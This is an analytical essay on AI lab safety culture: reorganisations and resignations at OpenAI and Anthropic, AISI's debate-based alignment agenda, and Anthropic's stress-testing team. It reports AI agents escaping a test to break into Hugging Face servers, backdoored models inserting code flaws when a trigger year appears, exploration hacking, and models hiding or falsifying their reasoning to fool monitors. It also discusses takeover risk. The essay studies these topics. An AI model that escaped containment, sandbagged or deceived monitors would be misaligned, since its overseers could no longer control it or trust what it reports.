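OpenAI once gave a team the job of spreading shared context. On September 25, 2024, Altman announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. The team was meant to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Data Phoenix reports that the team explained the mission to employees and the public, and tried to keep the company's internal operations consistent with it.

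This is the closest thing at OpenAI to the talks that Dario Amodei gives at Anthropic, but the team had only about seven people. OpenAI had 3,000 employees in mid-2025, so each team member would have had more than 400 colleagues to reach. The team also lacked a chief executive's power to both explain a decision and change it.

OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026 and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the other members had moved to new roles. Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist* reports that OpenAI called the change routine and said the members would do similar work elsewhere, without saying where. The decision could be sensible if the company wanted every group to think about the mission, but a task that belongs to everyone is easy to drop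 when a launch is due. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published anything about whether the team had changed what employees believed, so we can't say whether the team was failing.

Achiam left OpenAI in July 2026 after nearly nine years. He reportedly told staff that no single incident had led him to leave and that he would keep working on safe AI outside the major labs, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026).

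Context can also spread when people change jobs. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the former head of Preparedness, OpenAI's team for catastrophic risks, was running the company's recruiting by July 2025, according to OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025). In that job he could have done a lot to change who applied, but there is no public evidence on whether he did.

Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes" were a poor fit for much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. He does see a danger, since he signed a public statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. But because he didn't share the older safety researchers' outlook, the person with the largest audience inside the company was unlikely to spend his time passing it on.

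### The safety teams in late 2026

OpenAI merged the management of its safety and research teams in July 2026. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left after the change and that Saachi Jain took over as interim head. By August the company was calling Jain its head of safety.

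Mark Chen, the chief research officer, gave the reason in a memo quoted by WIRED. He wrote that the demands on safety were rising because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner. If Gao is right that teams in a big company drift apart by default, a merger could help, because safety researchers would hear about a new training method before the model was finished. The drawback is that one executive is now responsible for both the research and the checks on it.

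The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that both sides agree that separate leaders cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself. All report to Jain. Constantin worries that no single team sees all the risks. For example, two of these groups would have to work together to judge whether a model could hack its way out of a test and then retrain itself.

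Several people who knew the earlier history have left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, the former safety team leader Sandhini Agarwal, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year. They left during a wider change of executives before an expected stock-market listing. One of Axios' sources called the change an overdue clearing of underperforming leaders.

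David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in October. After three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", he wrote in an essay quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). This fits the tenure formula, since in a company that doubles every year and loses people at a rate of 0.20, only about 4% of the staff have been there that long.

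Robinson criticized the core of OpenAI's published approach, which the company calls *iterative deployment*. It releases a system, watches for problems and improves the safeguards. In a 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI said it now expects AGI to arrive through a series of gradually more capable systems rather than in one leap, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Robinson replied that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

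The disagreement depends on whether the worst failure at each stage is small enough to recover from. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The break-in can be read as a survivable warning by someone who favors iterative deployment, or as a sign of what comes next by Robinson.

OpenAI has also said publicly that it wants to preserve the ability to monitor models through their written reasoning, and in September Altman promised independent evaluators lasting access like that of employees. Both commitments appear in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired around the start of October. Tomek Korbak had co-written the company's safety strategy.

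The letter complicates the picture from 2024, because the three write that until their dismissal they could raise concerns, disagree openly and work closely with outside experts, and that this openness was part of what made OpenAI special. Their careers also show that self-selection is only a tendency, since Korbak had come from Anthropic, Jasmine Wang from the British government's AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni from Apollo Research, which studies misaligned AI. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. If the company has about 8,000 people, that is only 5% of them, but 13 times as many as worked on AGI safety at the start of 2024. Signing a petition takes much less commitment than choosing a career, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing.

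OpenAI said it fired the three for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to the letter, policies for the investigation were still taking shape, and all three followed the norms as they stood. Outsiders can't settle this, but the two sides disagree about what the rules were, and members of a group are supposed to share that understanding. The researchers ask OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups, so that employees don't have to guess.

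### Growth, commercial pressure and conflict

People who describe OpenAI's culture tend to run three causes together. They would leave different traces.

| Cause | Expected effect | Evidence at OpenAI | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | A smaller share of worried staff, and teams that rarely talk | Gao's and French-Owen's accounts | Why nearly half of the AGI safety staff left within months |
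| Commercial pressure | Less time and computing power for work without a near-term use | Leike's complaint, Gao on promotions, Robinson on launches | Why so many departures came soon after November 2023 |
| Conflict among leaders | Sudden exits and closures around the losing side | The end of Superalignment | Worries from before the conflict, and exits years after it |

The conflict peaked in November 2023, when the board fired Altman, saying it couldn't trust him to be candid. He was back within days, and board members focused on safety lost their seats. Sutskever, a board member, had voted to remove Altman. Aschenbrenner says the changes around Superalignment came after this, and the team was gone six months later. Kokotajlo says the crisis "sealed the deal" for him, but that he was already concerned about the culture.

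A shortage of computing power for Superalignment could equally mean that products needed the machines or that the team's leaders had lost influence. If other research without an obvious use was also short of support, commercial pressure would be the more likely cause. Gao says it was, though he was speaking generally and not about early 2024.

The causes also reinforced each other. Commercial success paid for new hires who had no stake in the older arguments about safety, so they had little reason to side with the safety researchers when the leaders fell out.

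Growth alone looks like the weakest of the three explanations, because Anthropic has recently grown faster than OpenAI did when it doubled each year, and the Washington Post still found Anthropic's staff tight-knit. But Anthropic's first employees mostly agreed about the danger, and its chief executive keeps repeating the argument to staff. OpenAI's safety researchers would have had to persuade a company that already had other priorities and where about half the staff were new each year.

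## New teams in Britain: the AI Security Institute and Arcadia Impact

In June 2023, Britain's science and technology department employed about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join that April. The government was assembling a taskforce to test the most capable models, so that AI companies wouldn't be the only judges of their own products. The taskforce grew into the AI Security Institute (AISI), which now has more than 100 technical staff. AISI's recruits had to build a shared culture while they were still recruiting colleagues, whereas Anthropic's first employees already shared much of their context when they started.

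### From one researcher to more than a hundred

At first the taskforce reported its researchers' combined years of experience instead of headcount. After 11 weeks, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said they had over 50 years of experience at the frontier of AI, compared with Rajkumar's three years. The total soon reached 150 years, according to *Frontier AI Taskforce*, Hogarth's second progress report as chair. AISI had over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), and by 2026 it put its technical staff at more than 100.

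A team's combined experience is a poor measure of its shared context. Ten people who each spent five years at a different lab have 50 years of experience between them but may have no working habits in common.

Growth from 30 people in May 2024 to 100 in mid-2026 is about 75% a year, which implies a median tenure of about 15 months if nobody left. These estimates are rough because both headcounts are minimums. AISI may soon grow faster. It has reported funding of £66 million a year, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October.

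### People from labs, universities and Whitehall

The first researchers came from DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and two other AI safety groups. Yarin Gal became research director and kept his post at Oxford. Ollie Ilott, who had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office, became director and led the civil servants. Hogarth, a technology investor, admitted he was still learning to speak "civil service". The taskforce also took people on secondment, including two founders of a nonprofit who came to design tests of AI's social effects.

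A mixture like this could easily have split into groups that each kept their old employer's habits, as Gao says happened at OpenAI. The best evidence on how the groups worked together comes from Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist until 2026. He had previously led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind (*Why I joined AISI*). In his farewell post, *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that some of his favorite experiences were meetings where experts in machine learning, law, policy and the civil service worked out how the government should engage with AI. He went from spending about 80% of his advising time on one technical topic to spending 80% of it on broader questions across most of the research teams, so he could tell one team what another had learned.

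Irving also explains why AISI split one of its early teams into several. For some risks, such as people misusing AI to make biological weapons, companies agree on the details of the threat and have defenses, so AISI's researchers can try to break them. For loss of control, experts disagree about whether the threat is plausible. When AISI began this work, no company had defenses to attack, so researchers had to simulate both sides. Someone who moved from the first kind of team to the second would have to learn a different standard of evidence.

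Irving calls AISI the first organization he has known to be "so uniformly filled with people taking AI seriously". Gao had nearly the opposite impression of OpenAI. Pay may explain part of the difference. The job advertisement *Sub Team Lead* lists a salary of £105,000 to £145,000 for running a group of researchers. A frontier lab would pay far more, so people who mainly want money have little reason to apply. But Irving was using his post to recruit his successor, so he would probably have left out most of his complaints.

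### A research agenda for people outside the field

In May 2025, AISI's alignment team published an agenda written partly for people who had never worked on AI safety. The agenda centers on the *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The team sketches such an argument for a proposed safety method, identifies the steps nobody can yet support, and turns each gap into a research problem. It then looks for experts to work on these problems, including mathematicians and cognitive scientists, and offers some of them funding.

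The team started with honesty. A dishonest system could hide what its developers most need to know, and many routes to large-scale harm involve deception. People could ask an honest system whether a plan might cause harm and use it for safety research with less fear of sabotage. The team also considers honesty easier to define and check than most other goals.

Its main example is *debate*, in which AI systems argue about a question and are rewarded according to a judge's verdict. A developer who relied on debate would have to defend four claims:

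1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
3. The systems will behave similarly after release.
4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

A recruit can use this list to see why a problem matters. For example, a model might deliberately avoid trying certain strategies in training so that training can't reinforce them. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*, and it would undermine the first claim.

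The team thought there were already enough alignment problems for ten times as many theorists to work on. It wrote that most of these problems don't depend on progress elsewhere, and that people can understand them without knowing the whole safety case. The team was therefore trying to divide the work into pieces that need less shared context. Google DeepMind's plan explains why a team chose its topics, while AISI's agenda includes individual questions that someone outside the team could take up.

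### One problem: judges who make predictable mistakes

In debate, people judge some of the smaller claims that the answer depends on. If their mistakes are random, they may largely cancel out. But people may be predictably wrong about certain topics, or there may be reliable ways to trick them. A system could then win by steering the argument toward those weak spots.

One problem in the agenda is to find rules that would keep a debater from consulting people on such questions, even though nobody knows in advance which questions they are. This teaches a newcomer what can go wrong, what a solution would do, and which assumption is off limits. The agenda's suggested starting point is a version of debate in which one system argues for an answer and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The second system might block the questions that exploit human bias.

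A reader objected that with a detailed enough model of a person, every error looks systematic, so the problem could grow as large as alignment. A team member replied with a more precise version of the problem, which assumes that people are wrong on some small fraction of questions and that nobody knows which. The rules should detect whether errors in the worst possible places could change the final answer, and report uncertainty if they could.

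Suppose a debate rests on 1,000 small questions and people get 1% of them wrong. Those ten errors can't reverse a majority vote of 600 to 400, but a single error can reverse an answer that depends on all 1,000 steps in a chain of reasoning, so in that case the system should report uncertainty.

A theorist could start from that version without an opinion on when powerful AI will arrive. However, it came from a reply to a comment. The agenda itself had only a few sentences on the problem, although the team promised a separate post. The agenda also relied on a proof that the team hadn't yet published, and the team admitted that many of the problems in it were "not concrete enough to work on yet".

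AISI's alignment team offered more help to outside researchers who won grants from its fund, giving them an experienced researcher to discuss ideas with throughout the project. According to Irving, the fund attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Even problems designed to need little context can take up a lot of experienced people's time. If every project took up the offer for one hour every two weeks, the calls would take 30 hours a week, close to a full-time job.

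### Eight people at Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, applied to the fund and promised to hire a team to work with AISI's alignment researchers. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (draganover and Robertson, 2026), published in June, describes the team's first four months. Andrew Draganov, the first author, is the research lead. He was taking part in LASR Labs, a training program run by Arcadia, when the nonprofit asked him to help with the application, and his role kept growing. Erin Robertson, the second author, was Arcadia's co-director.

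The team has eight people and three main projects. In the first, they try to understand what motivates a model, partly by generating documents that fully describe its behavior. In the second, they test whether debate works in practice and then try to apply it to less clear-cut questions. In the third, they build systems that automate alignment research.

The second project closely matches the first empirical problem on AISI's list, so the agenda seems to have reached at least one outside team. But we can't tell how much Arcadia's researchers learned from the agenda itself, because they also talk regularly with AISI's researchers.

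Arcadia hired seven researchers to start at the same time. It paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal. Applicants had to identify a gap in current safety research and explain how they would approach it and share the results. Arcadia graded the proposals anonymously.

| Lesson | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The work test and references reveal the most about research ability | A real hiring round, but nobody yet knows how well the hires will do |
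| Interviews mainly help to judge fit | Draganov's impression from the same round |
| It is hard to tell in advance which networking is worth the time | Draganov's experience, including much time he says he wasted on leads |
| How to establish a good team culture | Robertson's thinking before anyone joined, based partly on LASR Labs |

The first lesson is the best supported, though draganover and Robertson don't report how rejected applicants would have done. Results from MATS's somewhat similar test of research taste agreed only modestly with mentors' choices. Arcadia could check its test by comparing applicants' scores with the quality of their research a year later. This comparison wouldn't work if future applicants had rehearsed, so Draganov shares the test only privately.

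The lesson on networking is mostly opinion. Draganov found funders' suggestions useful because funders talk to many senior people, but he calls their advice a biased summary. A team that relies on it may also end up with the same view of the field as everyone else the funder talks to.

Robertson writes that Arcadia's team is too new for its leaders to claim that its culture is good, and that this isn't really for them to say. Her experience comes from LASR Labs, where she says teams of four spend 12 weeks writing a paper with a supervisor. Teams that short-lived don't have to maintain their culture through a change of leader, but Arcadia's had to almost immediately, because Robertson was due to leave at the end of June for Coefficient Giving, a funder that Arcadia had asked for money for computing. She disclosed that she already worked there part-time.

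### When the authors leave

AISI wrote down far more of its reasoning than Arcadia did, as one would expect of a larger organization that wanted strangers to join in. Arcadia's researchers could ask each other or AISI. Weber found that newcomers kept up a group's standards more often when they had seen its history, but Arcadia's seven recruits had almost none to see. They had to get their standards from Draganov, their previous jobs and the researchers at AISI.

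Relying on those researchers became riskier in June 2026, when Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts, Jacob Pfau and others from AISI's alignment team announced a new nonprofit, Resolution. Irving remained an adviser to AISI. The agenda is still online, but several of the people best able to explain it have moved.

AISI's recent vacancies suggest that its priorities have moved too. *Current openings at AI Security Institute* listed eight openings in October 2026, and the only one under "Alignment" was to lead work on modeling and reducing the risks of AI agents. According to *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, AISI was also hiring alignment researchers for its Red Team to look for signs of misalignment in frontier models. Neither post was obviously for work on the theory of debate, though a few vacancies are weak evidence of a change in direction.

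Resolution's founders argue that science moves fastest when talented people with research taste and context share a building and talk regularly. Separate organizations that exchanged ideas only every six months would get very few exchanges if superintelligence arrived within a few years. The founders plan to have 40 to 80 staff within two years but give each research director control over hiring and culture, to keep the advantages of a small team. They don't plan to hire people who need much mentoring, so other groups will have to train the next researchers.

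### What a government employer changes

AISI describes itself as a startup inside government, but its staff follow government rules. The 2023 taskforce applied its department's conflict-of-interest policy to all appointments, along with the standard rules on jobs taken after leaving government. Those job rules could put off a researcher who hopes to return to a frontier lab. AISI has had more freedom on pay. It advertised a 2025 alignment job outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital specialists, and its 2026 salaries include a technical allowance. Irving writes that friction with government has generally fallen, because teams that get results are allowed to do more things differently.

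The government can also change a team's priorities. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and strengthened its focus on security, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, then replaced Ilott as interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interpreted this as confirming the emphasis on national security. Henry de Zoete replaced Beaumont in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Jade Leung, who joined in October 2023 and later became vice-chair, is one of the few leaders who can tell newcomers about the early period firsthand.

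Newcomers can't learn all of AISI's research culture from public documents. *Our Research Agenda* says that AISI's work is too sensitive to publish in full, and it omits the details of research on dual-use science, which could also help someone make weapons. In 2024 Hogarth left readers "to speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy" that the team had overcome. By contrast, Draganov, at a nonprofit, was free to write that he had wasted a lot of time.

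Government researchers may have less freedom to speak in public but better access to people in power. On November 29, 2026, AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and published it that afternoon (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Few safety researchers can get a warning to a head of government within a day, but the decision to make this one public was Burnham's.

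## Dissent and resignations at Anthropic

AISI's researchers can warn the Prime Minister, but he decides how to respond. Anthropic's employees are in a similar position with their own leaders. They have several formal ways to object, and in 2026, as the company grew past 5,000 people, some also objected in public. These objections achieve little if leaders hear them and change nothing.

### A team that looks for faults

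In January 2024, Evan Hubinger announced Alignment Stress-Testing, a new team at Anthropic that then had two other members. Its job was to look for ways the company's alignment methods and safety tests could fail. If Anthropic's plans weren't going to work, the team was supposed to prove it so that the company would change course.

That October, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on how it will handle catastrophic risks. Hubinger (2024), in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, explained how his team fits into it:

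1. Staff test a new model and write a *capabilities report* on what it can do.
2. If the model needs protective measures, they write a *safeguards report* on those measures.
3. Hubinger's team looks for holes in both reports.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, consider the feedback and decide what to do.

Hubinger called his team a "second line of defense". The team apparently can't block a release, so its influence depends on convincing the two people in step 4.

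The team also builds models that misbehave, partly to have convincing evidence. In the experiment that led to the team's creation, researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code when the prompt stated that it was the following year. Further training to make the models helpful, honest and harmless didn't remove this behavior. If Anthropic later argues that a new model is safe, the team can check whether the same argument would wrongly clear one of these models. If nobody can make a good argument for safety, the misbehaving models could help persuade people that a pause is necessary.

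The clearest public example of an internal review is from October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Hubinger and Daniel Ziegler reviewed the report, and Anthropic published their review along with one by METR. However, this was a practice run on models already in use, so it doesn't show whether a bad review would delay a launch.

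Hubinger also told his 2024 audience that he was "the person to talk to" about concerns over Anthropic's safety practices, and he has asked readers of an online forum what the company should do differently. Staying this accessible gets harder as the company grows. If one employee in fifty brought him a concern each year, he would receive about 19 concerns a year at a company of 940 people and 106 at a company of 5,300.

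By September 2026 Hubinger was leading alignment science at Anthropic, so looking for faults in the company's plans evidently didn't end his career there. But his new job may also make him responsible for some of the work his team was set up to criticize.

### Reporting a breach

In the October 2024 policy, Anthropic also promised staff a way to report possible violations of it, anonymously if they wished. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or can go to the board if they concern that officer's conduct. Anthropic promised to investigate reports and protect those who make them from retaliation.

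An engineer could use this channel after learning that the company had released a model without finishing its safeguards report. It would be little help to an engineer who thought the required safeguards were too weak, because nobody would have broken a rule.

There seems to be no public case of an employee using the channel, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a count of reports. There may have been no breaches, or the company may have dealt with them quietly, or staff may not trust the channel enough to use it.

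### Agreements not to criticize the company

In mid-2024, soon after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, outsiders learned that Anthropic had also asked some departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company. Some of Anthropic's agreements also barred people from mentioning that they had signed.

A co-founder responded that July that Anthropic was removing such terms from its standard agreements, that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that the company wouldn't enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. He described some of the old agreements as unclear about secrecy, but former employees disputed this and said theirs had been explicit. The October 2024 policy then barred Anthropic from using such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

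This protection covers current and former staff as well as candidates. Zarkesh and Jacob Coxon both left in 2026 and openly criticized the company within months, which is consistent with the promise. But some people who spoke to the Washington Post about Anthropic's culture feared retaliation, and people can worry about references, friendships or future jobs even if they haven't signed anything.

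### The policy changes

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that the breach channel was meant to protect. Since 2023 the company had promised to stop training more capable models if it couldn't ensure adequate safeguards. Under the new version, according to *Time*, Anthropic promises a delay only if its leaders think both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

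Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told the magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while its competitors continued. He may be right that a pause by one company would mostly benefit less careful ones, but competitors could also have continued without Anthropic in 2023, when it made the promise.

The change also raises a problem for employees who have decided in advance what would make them leave. One employee who joined in 2021 keeps a written list of conditions for quitting and has published part of it. The list includes a severe or willful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and misleading the public about the policy. The employee also resolved not to treat pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet.

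A critic asked why the February change didn't count as a violation. In a narrow sense it wasn't one, because Anthropic followed its own procedure for amending the policy. But a company that can rewrite a commitment whenever it becomes burdensome never needs to violate one. An employee who wants a firmer list could name actions instead of policy violations, such as training a model with a certain dangerous ability before a specific safeguard is ready.

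### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned about two weeks before the company announced the new policy. In a public letter, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in the organization and in society. He hoped to study poetry and practice "courageous speech".

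Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work, and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

In his letter, Sharma does not identify any decision he opposed, so outsiders can check very little of it. The letter is consistent with him resigning because he lost an argument about the scaling policy, or because he wanted to do something else with his life.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

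Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes in full. He said the companies were racing toward AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

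He had been at Anthropic for only four months, but by the tenure formula about three in ten of his colleagues had been there no longer, so this is a weaker objection than it sounds. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he left two months before any of his Anthropic stock vested. That suggests he was sincere, though he kept his stock in OpenAI.

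Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He therefore had no breach to report. He objected to the company's strategy, which neither the breach channel nor the stress-testing team controls. It isn't clear whether he raised this objection with anyone senior before he left.

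Hubinger replied publicly the next day that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was doing what it could, but it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI, and it wasn't clear that it would find one. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo.

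Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) reports that The New York Times saw messages from an internal group chat. In one, an employee wrote that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. Another employee was glad he had.

These replies are good evidence that people at a company of about 5,000 could still say alarming things about it to each other, and that senior researchers could do so under their own names. But the belief that AI might kill everyone is hardly dissent at Anthropic, where the chief executive has told staff much the same since 2022. Hubinger needed more nerve to say that the company has no adequate plan. Saying that it should stop training models would take still more, and he didn't do that in his reply.

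Dario Amodei answered Coxon within a week. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," he told CNN, according to paddo. The day before, he had published an essay on slowing AI development. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him arguing that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

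| Issue | Coxon | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Is the danger real? | Yes | Yes |
| What should happen to AI development? | It may need a temporary ban on making models more capable | It should slow down, without halting training or technical progress |
| Who should decide? | Not a private company | Anthropic sets its own pace and invites outside evaluators to watch, in paddo's summary |

Paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That seems too harsh, because a chief executive who publicly calls for a slower pace makes it easier for employees to ask why a launch can't wait. But we also can't credit Coxon's resignation for the essay. Four chief executives took part in its launch, so preparations had probably begun before he resigned. And Anthropic had already said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to Associated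 Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

Coxon kept up his criticism from outside. Nolan reports that Coxon joined more than 100 protesters at Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company went public. They demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI.

### Two dozen anonymous sources

Five days after that protest, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Her sources said researchers had struggled to contain or control these models in tests. The models were also getting better at hiding their reasoning, or at writing a false account of it to satisfy monitors.

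Some people inside the companies thought the problem was fixable, and others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only.

Anthropic's spokesperson responded to that last idea by saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. The delay is the kind of concrete decision that worried employees want, but we don't know whether their objections influenced it.

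Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates but doesn't say how many work at Anthropic, so her report, like other anonymous accounts, can't show how common the worry is there. It is stronger evidence about the range of opinion. If some employees argue for ending the training of new models, which is most of what a frontier lab does, disagreement has not disappeared. Researchers and employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several at frontier companies said their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Amodei and Sam Altman both talk publicly about severe risks, so more talk from them probably wouldn't reassure employees who doubt their leaders will choose safety when it becomes expensive.

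### A recruit who published his doubts

Joe Carlsmith's beliefs when he joined Anthropic were close to Coxon's at the time of leaving. Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, announced in November 2025 that he was going to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. In the same post, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits. He wrote that Anthropic could play an important role in such a disaster, that no company had an adequate plan, and that no private company should be able to impose this risk on everyone.

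He went because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. He thought the AI industry would be worse without Anthropic, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He also thought a person can do good inside an organization that does harm overall.

Carlsmith then went through the ways the job might bend his judgment or what he says in public.

| Possible influence | What he planned | What could still go wrong |
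|---|---|---|
| Limits on what he may publish | Anthropic approves only writing about his work there. Elsewhere he speaks for himself and keeps its communications staff informed | Informal pressure, confidential information and lack of time |
| Colleagues who share a worldview | He published his main views before joining and will stay in touch with people who hold others | He may come to agree with his colleagues for bad reasons |
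| Salary and stock | He will try to stay comfortable with leaving, and with the stock losing value | Some financial pull remains |
| People taking his job as an endorsement | He wrote the post, including his disagreements with the company | Some will notice only where he works |

The risk in the second row is the hardest to guard against. Suppose that in two years Carlsmith thinks the danger is half as large as he does now. He might have learned something from the people who build the models, or he might have absorbed his colleagues' opinions, and he could have trouble telling which. Zarkesh recognized the extent of the bias at Anthropic only after leaving. Carlsmith reasonably refuses to promise never to move toward his colleagues' views, since keeping that promise would mean ignoring good arguments. But because he published his starting views, other people can see how far he has moved and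 ask him why.

He also admits that hiring people like him has a downside. So many safety researchers already work at Anthropic that their opinions may become too similar, and people may be less willing to criticize the company. He decided to accept that risk in his own case.

Anthropic's communications staff saw Carlsmith's post before he published it, and it still contains a blunt warning about the company. That is a good sign for candor, but he was already a well-known writer and could negotiate terms before he accepted the job. An engineer hired in the same month would probably have had less leverage.

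He thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. A reader asked him what conditions would make that the right choice. Employees could more easily hold the company to an answer if they agreed on one beforehand.

### What a resignation can't show

Outsiders can't easily judge a company's candor from the disagreements they happen to see. Loud arguments may mean people feel safe to speak, or that they no longer expect quieter objections to work. Silence could mean agreement or fear. A resignation shows that one person didn't get what they wanted, but they may have had a full hearing and lost to a better argument.

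Two imaginary companies, with invented numbers, show how little we can learn from counting resignations:

| | Objections often work | Objections rarely work |
|---|---|---|
| Employees with a serious objection | 100 | 100 |
| Raise it inside the company | 80 | 20 |
| Get a decision changed | 40 | 2 |
| Don't get a change | 60 | 98 |
| Share of those people who resign in public | 5% | 3% |
| Public resignations | 3 | 3 |

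Outsiders would see three resignations at each company. A smaller share of people resign at the second company because more people there are afraid to speak up or think speaking up would be pointless. The useful information is in the middle rows, and almost none of it is public for Anthropic.

Anthropic could collect it by keeping a log of serious objections to its safety decisions. Each entry would need to include:

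- the date, and whether the decision was still open when the person objected
- the year the person joined, and their kind of job
- the answer they received, and who gave it
- whether the decision changed, and what the change cost in money or delay
- whether the person was still at the company a year later, and in what role.

The joining dates would let the company test whether staff stayed candid as it grew. If people hired in 2026 objected about as often as people hired in 2022, and won about as often, that would be a good sign. The cost of each change matters because leaders could otherwise look responsive by giving way only on small things. An anonymous survey could estimate how many people kept an objection to themselves, which the log can't show. METR or another outside group could check the log without publishing anyone's name.

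Some objections are wrong, so a high success rate wouldn't be good in itself. The log should also record what each person expected to happen, so that someone can later check who was right. Coxon has already predicted that the pressure to race will make companies "skip steps in the oversight process". Anthropic could check this by recording every step it skips before a launch and why.

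## Should a safety team share one threat model?

In a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's main safety team, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely. Yet when Wiblin asked which outside research had helped Google DeepMind most, Shah named Redwood's work on AI control.

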